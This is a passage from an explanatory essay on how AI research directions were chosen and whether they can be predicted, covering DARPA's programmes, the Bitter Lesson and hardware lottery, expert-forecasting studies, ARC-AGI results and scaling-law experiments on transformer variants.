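The engineers built parallel inference machines and made advances in languages for parallel programming. But the machines failed commercially because ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy specialized ones.

The Japanese project alarmed U.S. officials. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and committed $1 billion to it over ten years, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The agency chose three demonstrations: an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, a vehicle that could drive itself across country, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

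The Apollo programme had also set a spectacular goal, but its engineers relied on established science, whereas Strategic Computing needed fundamental advances to arrive on schedule. Its contractors had trouble meeting their milestones. The private investment that followed DARPA's money went largely into expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, argued that these systems were brittle because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. Many of them ran on expensive computers built for LISP, the programming language McCarthy had invented for AI. The market for these computers collapsed after Sun Microsystems undercut them with general-purpose workstations.

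Speech recognition turned out better. DARPA first funded it in 1971, with $3 million a year for five years and a target vocabulary of 1,000 words. Most of the teams tried to give the computer context, such as who was speaking and what that person was likely to mean. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, used only statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another, and their program soon outperformed the others. DARPA then cancelled the planned second phase because people disagreed about whether the first had met its target.

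IBM hired the Bakers and kept working on speech recognition, though its computer needed about an hour to decode one sentence. DARPA returned to speech in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, this time with common annual tests for every group. The Bakers' own company, Dragon Systems, had DARPA contracts from 1986 and released a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary in 1997.

The National Research Council concludes from this that funders should support competing approaches, including some outside the mainstream, because nobody could have predicted that statistics would win. It also reports that the annual tests quickly spread the best technique to every group, but may have narrowed the range of techniques that anyone tried.

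The speech programme counts as a success partly for planning and partly for outsiders. DARPA chose the problem, funded years of work on it and eventually measured progress well, but it did not choose the method and very nearly gave up.

### Concentrated bets that paid off

DeepMind built AlphaGo to beat the best human players at Go, a goal as definite as any in Strategic Computing. The team trained neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and combined them with a search through possible continuations. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Many experts had thought this was about ten years away.

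AlphaGo's designers had advantages that the contractors of the 1980s lacked. Each of the program's main components had already worked on some task, and the program could play millions of games against itself and find out at once who had won. In these respects the project was more like Apollo than like the self-driving vehicle.

OpenAI, founded in 2015, began with a varied set of projects. One team trained a system to play the video game Dota 2, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. Another taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, though it solved the hardest scrambles only about one time in five. The language-model project was much smaller. Training GPT-1 in 2018 took a month on eight graphics chips, while that year's Dota system used 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores. By OpenAI's figures, the Dota system used roughly 800 times as much computation in total.

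In 2018, OpenAI spent more on computing for its Dota-playing system than for the language models that later became its priority. The Dota system could do little besides play the game, and by 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team, which was short of data. The language models got better at many tasks as they grew, so OpenAI moved its effort to them. GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1.

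Some of the dissent at this point was well informed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) compared the race to build larger models to building "a ladder to the moon". She cited an estimate that GPT-3 had cost over $12 million to train, and an image-recognition model whose accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80% when its designers nearly doubled its parameters. The brain is still far more efficient, as she argued, but she underestimated how much language models would gain from further growth.

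GPT doesn't clearly support either exploring or concentrating resources, because OpenAI found it through a side project that few people would have missed, and then made it valuable by concentrating money on it. The Dota project also proved useful, because PPO, the learning algorithm it had tested at large scale, later helped train ChatGPT to follow instructions.

### The bitter lesson

If the ideas that won in AI follow a pattern, researchers could use it to choose the next one. Sutton (2019) proposes the best-known pattern in *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten all others by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually work as if the computation available to them will stay fixed, in which case the way to get better results is to build in what people know about the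 problem. But much more computation becomes available soon after a typical project ends, and a method that can use it overtakes the handcrafted one.

*The Bitter Lesson* uses chess as an example. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of positions. According to notes on the essay, this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to use human understanding of the game. The Bakers' victory in speech recognition fits the same pattern.

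In a passage that also circulates as *The bitter lesson of AI research*, Sutton advises researchers to stop building our ideas about space, objects or other minds into AI systems, and to build only methods that can discover such things. On this view, a linguist who joins a laboratory should not add grammar to the model.

Soon after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that successful systems did contain human knowledge. He pointed to convolutional networks such as AlexNet, whose designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. Sutton can fairly answer that this knowledge is very general, and that later image models based on the transformer did without most of it once they had enough data.

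The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the lesson has kept working but asks which problems it applies to. Chess, Go and speech all have clear measures of success, and the lesson may hold less well for problems that lack them.

A more serious weakness is that the lesson gives little guidance on *which* general method to choose. The planners of the Fifth Generation project wanted to apply a general method, logical inference, with massive parallel computation. Their plan was consistent with Sutton's later essay, and it still failed. In hindsight, logic was not general enough, but few people had shown this in 1982.

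### The hardware lottery

Hooker's explanation gives more weight to luck. An idea wins what she calls the *hardware lottery* when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices, and the graphics chips that solved the problem were developed for games and films. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

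Programming languages had a similar effect. LISP and Prolog made it easy to write logical rules but awkward to build neural networks, and until the mid-1990s AI departments expected students to learn at least one of them. According to Olazaran's history, ARPA-funded symbolic AI centres also monopolised access to computers in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

Hooker thinks the hardware lottery is getting worse because chipmakers now design chips for the neural networks that companies already use. Her example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on these specialised chips.

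Most of Hooker's advice is for funders and toolmakers. She wants them to fund hardware that has no immediate commercial use and make it easy to test one algorithm on many kinds of machine. An individual researcher could at least consider whether a disappointing result is due to the idea or to the chip it ran on. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) goes further and recommends writing algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. That would be hard for someone on a three-year grant, since by Hooker's figures a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop.

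The main difficulty with Hooker's account, as she concedes, is that it is hard to find out whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks may have been held back by hardware, or they may not be very good. Hardware was not the only thing missing before 2012, since AlexNet also needed over a million labelled photographs. *Lottery* is also a misleading word for cases like the transformer, whose inventors designed it to suit the chips they had. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that concentrating on whatever runs well can speed up progress, as it did after AlexNet, but may also lock the field into one class of models.

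Sutton and Hooker agree on many of the methods that succeeded, but they would give different advice to a researcher whose general learning method runs badly on graphics chips. By Sutton's argument, the researcher should persist because computation will get cheaper. Hooker would reply that it will get cheaper mostly for matrix multiplication, so the researcher could wait twenty years and benefit very little. Her advice seems sounder for now, because so much of the new hardware is built for a single kind of model.

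### The ideas that stayed useless

Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the Office of Naval Research for many years, told Olazaran that he had lost count of the scientists who said they needed just "one more year" or one more million dollars. Some were presumably right, but most probably weren't, and hardly anyone has written a history of their work.

Drawing lessons only from the research bets that succeeded, while ignoring those that failed, is *survivorship bias*. Hinton's persistence looks wise because neural networks succeeded. For every neglected idea that succeeded, many others stayed useless, and some of their supporters were just as clever and stubborn as Hinton.

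The surviving histories are also unreliable. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history of neural networks was a kind of fairy tale in which he had been given a part. The abstract of *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) traces the official version, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. People rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

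The evidence for the bitter lesson has a similar problem. The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. But conference proceedings contain only accepted papers, so they show what the field came to favour but not how the rejected work would have done with the same resources.

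Some invented numbers show how far the bias can mislead, and also why correcting it does not settle the argument.

| | Neglected directions | Popular directions |
|---|---|---|
| Number tried | 1,000 | 100 |
| Number that became important | 5 | 10 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 10% |
| Cost of each | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Cost per success | $10 million | $20 million |

A neglected idea has a one in 200 chance of success, which should alarm a young researcher with only one career. Someone who reads only about the fifteen successes may think the chance is good, because a third of them came from outsiders. A funder might still prefer neglected ideas, because they are so cheap that each success costs half as much as one from a popular direction. If each neglected idea cost $150,000 instead, the popular directions would be the better buy.

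A fair test of "back the outsiders" would therefore have to start from a past date, say 1975, and list every research direction that people were then pursuing or proposing. Evaluators would have to use records from the time, such as grants and conference programmes, to identify the neglected directions, since hindsight makes any eventual winner look more neglected than it was. They would then count the successes and failures in both groups, and estimate how much money and how many years of work each direction took and how much each success was worth. They should also estimate how much later each success would have come without the early support.

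Whether an earlier bet looks like a success depends heavily on the dates chosen. Neural networks were fashionable in 1958 and again in 1988, but neglected in 1975. Someone assessing them from 1975 to 1985 would have called them a failure, while someone who continued to 2012 would have called them perhaps the greatest success in the field. Many of the true failures left behind only a rejected grant application or an unfinished thesis, so counting them would require long archival research.

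## Can experts tell in advance which route will work?

A researcher choosing a direction this year will probably ask experts in AI. They have strong opinions about the routes to general intelligence, and a few have stated theirs in a form that others can check. Controlled studies have also examined the smaller question of how well experts predict the results of individual projects.

### The AAAI survey

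The most quoted survey on routes to general intelligence appears in *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies. The report combines the views of a panel of 24 experienced researchers with a survey of the wider community. 76% of survey respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence.

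The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students, so few of them can have been training the largest models. Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (systems with a physical body). Three-quarters of the embodied AI group agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but about as many had said the theme was relevant to their own work. AAAI warns about this bias. The 76% figure is presumably biased in a similar way, since it covers only people who chose to answer questions about general intelligence.

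Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the question as one about scaling up large language models, but the survey's wording, "current AI approaches", is broader. Someone who wants world models and someone who wants symbolic rules could both have answered "very unlikely", so the result shows what most respondents doubted but not what they would have backed instead.

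The survey's questions on reasoning came closest to addressing a particular route. In their answers, 61.8% of respondents estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at human level, and about a quarter put the figure at 75% or more. Later results count against this estimate. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language. A defender of the majority view could reply that contest mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, and that nobody has said how to measure the symbolic share of a system.

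The judgment of the 76% has held up so far, in the sense that models have improved enormously and still did badly at open-ended research in the November 2026 tests described earlier. But it is hard to see what would have counted against it, because the question had no date and did not specify whether "current approaches" included the reinforcement learning that produced much of the later progress. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models were appearing, so some respondents may have counted these models as a current approach and others as something new.

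### Chollet's test

François Chollet tied his doubts about language models to a test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He argued that a high score on a familiar task shows little, because a developer can achieve it with enough training data. So he designed the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles is nearly useless. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

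For five years the results supported Chollet. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, though language models had become far larger in between. In June 2024 Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn attention and money away from everything else.

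Six months later, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance and said that nobody could have got the same result by using more computation on GPT-4. ARC Prize then released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has more complicated grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim.

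| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| Early 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The last score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports 62.7% with the standard harness, which it uses to compare companies, and 99.9% with a harness that uses memory features designed by OpenAI.

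People who favour scaling can point out that the large laboratories' general-purpose models, not a separate school of program synthesis, won this contest within two years of Chollet's complaint. Chollet can answer that making models larger had achieved almost nothing on his puzzles, and that scores rose only once models began to reason at length before answering, which was a new idea. Each side is right about part of the history, and higher scores will not settle whether reasoning models count as a success for scaling or for a new idea.

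Chollet has a mixed record as a forecaster. He correctly predicted that pre-training alone would not solve his puzzles, when many people expected it would. But he was wrong about where the solution would come from, since it grew out of the models he thought were holding the field back. A funder who listened to him in June 2024 would have learned about a real weakness of language models, but might well have funded the wrong alternative.

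### A bet on the transformer

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, two machine-learning researchers, made a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet yes and Rush bet no. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on the same question, lists these terms.

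The bet is not due yet, but Frankle looks very likely to win. As far as outsiders can tell, the leading language models are still transformers or close relatives. Any dispute will most likely be over what counts as "transformer-like", because some laboratories now build hybrids. Most layers in these models use a linearised form of attention, which is mathematically close to a recurrent network, and only the remaining layers use the original 2017 form.

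Forecasters were less sure beforehand. At one point, forecasters on Manifold gave transformers a 64% chance of winning. On a nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, 16 forecasters gave 90%. These estimates may come from different dates, so the gap doesn't show that one group was better informed.

One trader on Manifold abandoned a bet against the transformer after coming to expect that researchers would mostly stop searching for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead. If that is why the transformer keeps its lead, Frankle will have correctly predicted how researchers would spend their time, but the result will be weaker evidence about whether there was a better architecture to find. The bet also doesn't distinguish between the routes very well, because many world models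 use transformers too.

### Predicting which of two ideas does better

The outcomes of bets on research directions become clear so rarely that nobody can build up a track record. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two methods for the same task would score higher, a question they could repeat hundreds of times. They took methods and results from papers at leading AI conferences, and compared only methods that the same paper had tested side by side. The winner was the method that did better on more of the benchmarks, and each pair had at least three.

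Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs of methods from language processing, on five topics such as reasoning and handling long texts. For each topic, five researchers with a background in it read descriptions of the methods, with the results removed, and picked the winners. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as tossing a coin. Using only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, raised the score to only 60%.

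The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. On average, an expert sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, while five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time.

With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points in each direction. Experts might really be right 60% of the time, which would be useful to someone who makes many such decisions. The study rules out that specialists can usually identify the better method from a description in ten minutes. It does not show how they would do with a week to think or with small experiments of their own.

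The team then trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising older papers. This system got 64.4% on the experts' 45 pairs and 77% on the full test of 1,585. Without the training, GPT-4.1 got about 52%. The scoring was strict for the models, because an answer counted only if the model chose the same idea again when the order of the two was swapped.

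The 77% is the study's most important result because it means the published literature contained information about which methods would win that the experts were failing to use. Wen and colleagues tested whether the system relied on superficial cues, for instance by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. Its accuracy held up fairly well, though they concede that they can't rule out such cues entirely. On 33 pairs involving new, unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this part of the evidence is weak.

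*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for the same task, using results from public leaderboards. Each question again has a goal, two competing ideas and a benchmark for comparing them.

### Ratings before and after the work

A laboratory deciding what to fund usually wants to know whether a project will be worth the trouble, as well as which method scores higher. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this by having 43 researchers carry out ideas that experts had already rated. Each researcher received a randomly chosen idea from their preferred topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24.

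The researchers spent an average of 103 hours building and testing the idea, then wrote a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Si and colleagues then compared these scores with those that reviewers had given the ideas alone. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean the early scores predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean they did not predict them at all.

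| Score (1–10) | Source of idea | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | Human | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Excitement | AI | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | Human | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness | AI | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | Human | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| Overall | AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

When the ideas were only proposals, reviewers preferred the AI's on every measure. After the ideas were tested, the AI's scores fell by between one and two points on each measure, and its advantage disappeared. The reviewers' comments partly explain the drop. Many had scored a proposal on the assumption that it would work, and one wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once they saw experiments, reviewers noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely beat a simple alternative.

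The human ideas are more useful to someone choosing among colleagues' proposals. Their average effectiveness score hardly changed, so the early reviewers had judged the group as a whole very well. But the correlation of 0.02 means they had almost no success predicting which ideas would be effective.

With only 19 ideas, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be distinguishable from zero with the usual confidence, so a moderate ability to predict could have gone unnoticed. All the ideas also concerned ways of prompting language models and had to fit into three months, and experts might do better when the proposals differ more.

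### Conference reviews and later citations

Part of the trouble may lie in the later scores, because reviewers disagree even about finished work. In 2014, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, measured this disagreement by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

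The two committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the experiment, and most of their agreement was on rejections. Of the 43 papers the first committee accepted, the second accepted only 22. With other reviewers, about half of the papers at the conference would have been different. If the second committee had chosen at random, it would have accepted about 10 of the 43.

To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

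$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$, $f_i$ is the quality on which reviewers agree, $b_j$ is the reviewer's overall generosity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Across about 6,000 reviews, the variances of $f_i$, $b_j$ and $\epsilon_{ij}$ were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, personal opinion accounted for 1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation in scores.

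They also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. For the 414 accepted papers they could trace, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so the scores did not detectably predict later influence. For 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that reviewers in 2014 were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

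We should be a little cautious about this because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation nearly always shrinks when one looks only at the top of a range. Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance, since they depend on how popular a topic is. Still, these reviewers had the complete papers, including the results, and could not tell which of the accepted ones would matter, and someone judging a proposal has much less information.

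*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) describes a NeurIPS 2021 repeat of the experiment, in which about half of the accepted papers would again have changed with different reviewers.

Cortes and Lawrence do not think more agreement would necessarily be better. If every committee accepted the papers with the longest reference lists, they would all agree and be wrong. When reviewers are bound to make mistakes, some variation among them can keep one type of paper from being rejected every time, a protection that neural networks did not have in the 1970s.

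### From single projects to whole routes

If experts can't say which of two prompting methods will score higher, that is some evidence that they can't say whether world models will beat language models. The question about prompting is in many ways easier, because it has a definite answer within months and falls inside the expert's own specialty. The success of a route also depends on chips, data and money that do not exist yet. Someone who understood neural networks perfectly in 1990 could not have predicted from that knowledge that video games would pay for the hardware.

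But the inference is weaker than it looks, because the two methods in each pair were often close in performance, and both were usually good enough for a researcher to take seriously. A doctor may be unable to say which of two similar drugs works slightly better, and still know that both work better than bloodletting. Routes to general intelligence might differ from one another by much more than two prompting methods do.

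Large patterns can also be easier to predict than their details. Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which didn't specify which clever method would win next, held up well over the nine years after he wrote it down. Sutton's bitter lesson is a similarly broad forecast. But other able people made equally broad forecasts in the opposite direction, and the ones that failed are now mostly forgotten, so a single forecast that came true isn't enough to tell good judgement from luck.

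The clearest difference between the two cases is the chance to practice. Wen and colleagues got from 52% to 77% by training their model on thousands of contests that had already finished. Nobody could assemble a training set like that for routes to general intelligence, because there are only a few candidates and none has reached it yet. The nearest historical case, symbolic AI against neural networks, lasted for decades, and the apparent winner changed several times. An expert with a gift for judging routes would have had almost no chance to develop it, and a funder would have no way to tell that expert from others who are only confident.

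The studies of small comparisons found that experts in a subject cannot reliably predict even the results of next month's experiments. This removes one reason to trust people who say they can rank routes to general intelligence, though it does not prove that ranking them is impossible. A stronger reason for doubt is that no one has a record of picking the right routes.

Experts may be more useful for criticising a route than for choosing one. Reviewers at NeurIPS recognised weak papers better than they recognised important ones, and Chollet was right about what pre-training lacked but misjudged what would supply it. Criticism can also mislead, as Minsky and Papert's guess about networks with more layers did.

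## Do small experiments predict what works at large scale?

When experts can't predict which of two methods will work better, researchers can train a small version of each and compare them. A model with about a billion parameters trains overnight on one machine with eight AI chips, so most groups can run the comparison. If the method that worked better at that size always worked better at large sizes too, people would have much less reason to argue about research directions.

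### Scaling laws and crossing curves

Developers follow a language model's training by its *loss*, a number that is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss falls in a very regular way:

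$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training, $C_c$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.05. Since $10^{-0.05}$ is about 0.89, ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of data.

A better constant gives the same percentage improvement at every size, while a better exponent gives an improvement that grows with size. A method with a worse constant but a better exponent than another will therefore start behind and eventually overtake it.

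In this invented example, an established method A has a loss of $3.0 \times C^{-0.05}$ and its rival B has a loss of $3.3 \times C^{-0.07}$, where $C$ is the computation used, measured in multiples of a small trial. The last column gives the computation A would need to match B's loss, divided by the computation B used.

| Computation | Loss of A | Loss of B | A's computation ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|
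| 1 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.81 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.39 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 37 |

In the small trial, B needs nearly seven times as much computation as A to reach the same loss, so most teams would drop B. With about 117 times the trial's computation, A and B reach the same loss. At a million times the trial's computation, A needs 37 times as much as B to reach the same loss.

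A team that also ran the trial at ten times the size would see B catching up but could not reliably predict when B would overtake. If B's exponent were 0.06, its loss in the second run would be 2.87 instead of 2.81, a difference of about 2%, but B would overtake at nearly 14,000 times the trial's size instead of 117 times.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, on the same text. The LSTMs predicted words near the beginning of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later words less accurately. A researcher who had compared the two only on short passages might have concluded that they were equally good.

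Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the efficiency gap between transformers and LSTMs changes with computation. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the amount of computation used in 2017, the gap was about 77 times.

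The transformer had a better scaling exponent than the LSTM, but it was also ahead at the smallest sizes in these experiments, so their curves never crossed. From a small test, researchers would have picked the right architecture but badly underestimated its importance. The transformer is not a precedent for the claim that a struggling method will win at scale.

The size of this effect changes explanations of AI's progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its main model left out changes in exponents, which seemed negligible in the data. Gundlach and colleagues tested the improvements from that period on small models and found a combined efficiency gain of less than ten times. Undoing several years of refinements to the transformer raised its loss but hardly changed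 its exponent.

They then extrapolated their curves to 2023 levels of computation and got a total gain of 3,360 times. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a correction to the scaling law accounts for a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two make up 88% of the gain.

That correction shows how small experiments can mislead people. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that for every tenfold increase in computation, developers make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original experiments. At those sizes the two recipes are about equally efficient, so the error would have been hard to notice.

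The extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues is itself long, reaching about a million times the computation at which their fitted curves begin. They found that the two changes still explain most of the gain if the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. They concede that very few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and that an undiscovered setting might narrow the gap.

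*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. Researchers had ever larger computers to develop methods on, which may be why the methods they found work best at large scale. If computing budgets had stayed flat since 2012, the same people might have found methods that help small models much more. The record may therefore exaggerate how often good ideas need a huge computer.

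### Retesting changes to the transformer

Most research on architecture proposes a change to the transformer and reports that it helps. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 such changes in one codebase at Google. They trained a model with each change on the same text and tested it on question answering, summarising and other tasks. The baseline was a standard transformer with 223 million parameters.

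Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small adjustments, designs that had more parameters or trained more slowly, and designs first developed in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the new versions, and all six who replied said the versions were correct.

The experiment kept the training settings fixed, which could be unfair to a method that needs different ones. So the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, one of the disappointing designs. Only two beat its first result. The best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, while the standard transformer had reached 2.182 without special tuning.

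Tests at this size can still be useful, since several of the 2021 winners remain in use. SwiGLU, a change to the layers between the attention layers, improved the loss and the score on every downstream task. RMS normalisation, a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside a network in range, also improved results and sped up training. Both are now standard in open models such as Llama and Qwen, which are far larger than the 223-million-parameter models tested.

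In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested whether architectures rank the same at different model sizes. They trained over 100 models from ten architecture families, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One family was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had found by modifying the original Transformer. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tests on which higher scores are better.

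| Size | Loss, standard | Loss, Evolved | SuperGLUE, standard | SuperGLUE, Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer scores slightly higher on SuperGLUE at the two smallest sizes and clearly lower at the largest. Its lead at the small sizes may be chance, since random variation between training runs can easily be that large. Its deficit at the largest size is harder to attribute to chance, although the two XL models do not match exactly in parameters or computation.

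The Performer uses a linear form of attention that takes less compute than standard attention. Going from the base to the large model improved its loss by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the standard transformer. Tay and colleagues concluded that the standard transformer scaled best of the ten architectures, even though it was not the best at every size.

The alternatives that looked good at small sizes tended to lose their advantage at larger ones, so a promising small result needs checking at scale as much as a disappointing one does. But the comparison may have favored standard transformers, because Google's engineers had spent years learning how to train large ones and had far less practice with the alternatives. The team warned that it had scaled its largest Switch Transformer, a model that activates only part of its network for each word, in "a pretty sub-optimal way".

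Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the 2021 exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*. They compared 19 changes with a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the standard model three times from different random starts. Its average accuracy on 12 tests varied by about 0.2 percentage points, so they treated any gain below about half a point as possible noise.

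Six changes appeared to help, but only two remained after correcting for the number of ideas tested. Without that correction, someone who tests 19 useless ideas at the usual 5% standard has a 62% chance of at least one false success. The team then tried to train a 3-billion-parameter model with one of the two changes, and the run broke down. Two more attempts from new starting points broke down at about the same stage.

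Seven other promising changes did train successfully at 3 billion parameters, and all seven still beat the standard model, but their order changed completely. The best at the smaller size came sixth at the larger size, and one whose result had been within the noise came first. The small trials showed that these changes were worth having but not which was best, even though the larger models were only two and a half times bigger.

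The study offers less evidence that changes that do harm at small scale also do harm at larger scale. Of the changes that clearly did harm at 1.2 billion parameters, only two completed training at 3 billion. Both had failed badly at the smaller size, so the study doesn't show whether mildly harmful changes would do better at the larger one. One of the two, called attention residuals, comes from the laboratory behind the Kimi models, which reports benefits in a much larger system. Attention residuals may hurt small models and help large ones, or Zhao and colleagues' version may differ from the original in a way that affects the result.

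They also found that loss can be a poor predictor of accuracy. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut accuracy on the tests by 16 percentage points.

### The optimiser whose advantage shrank and came back

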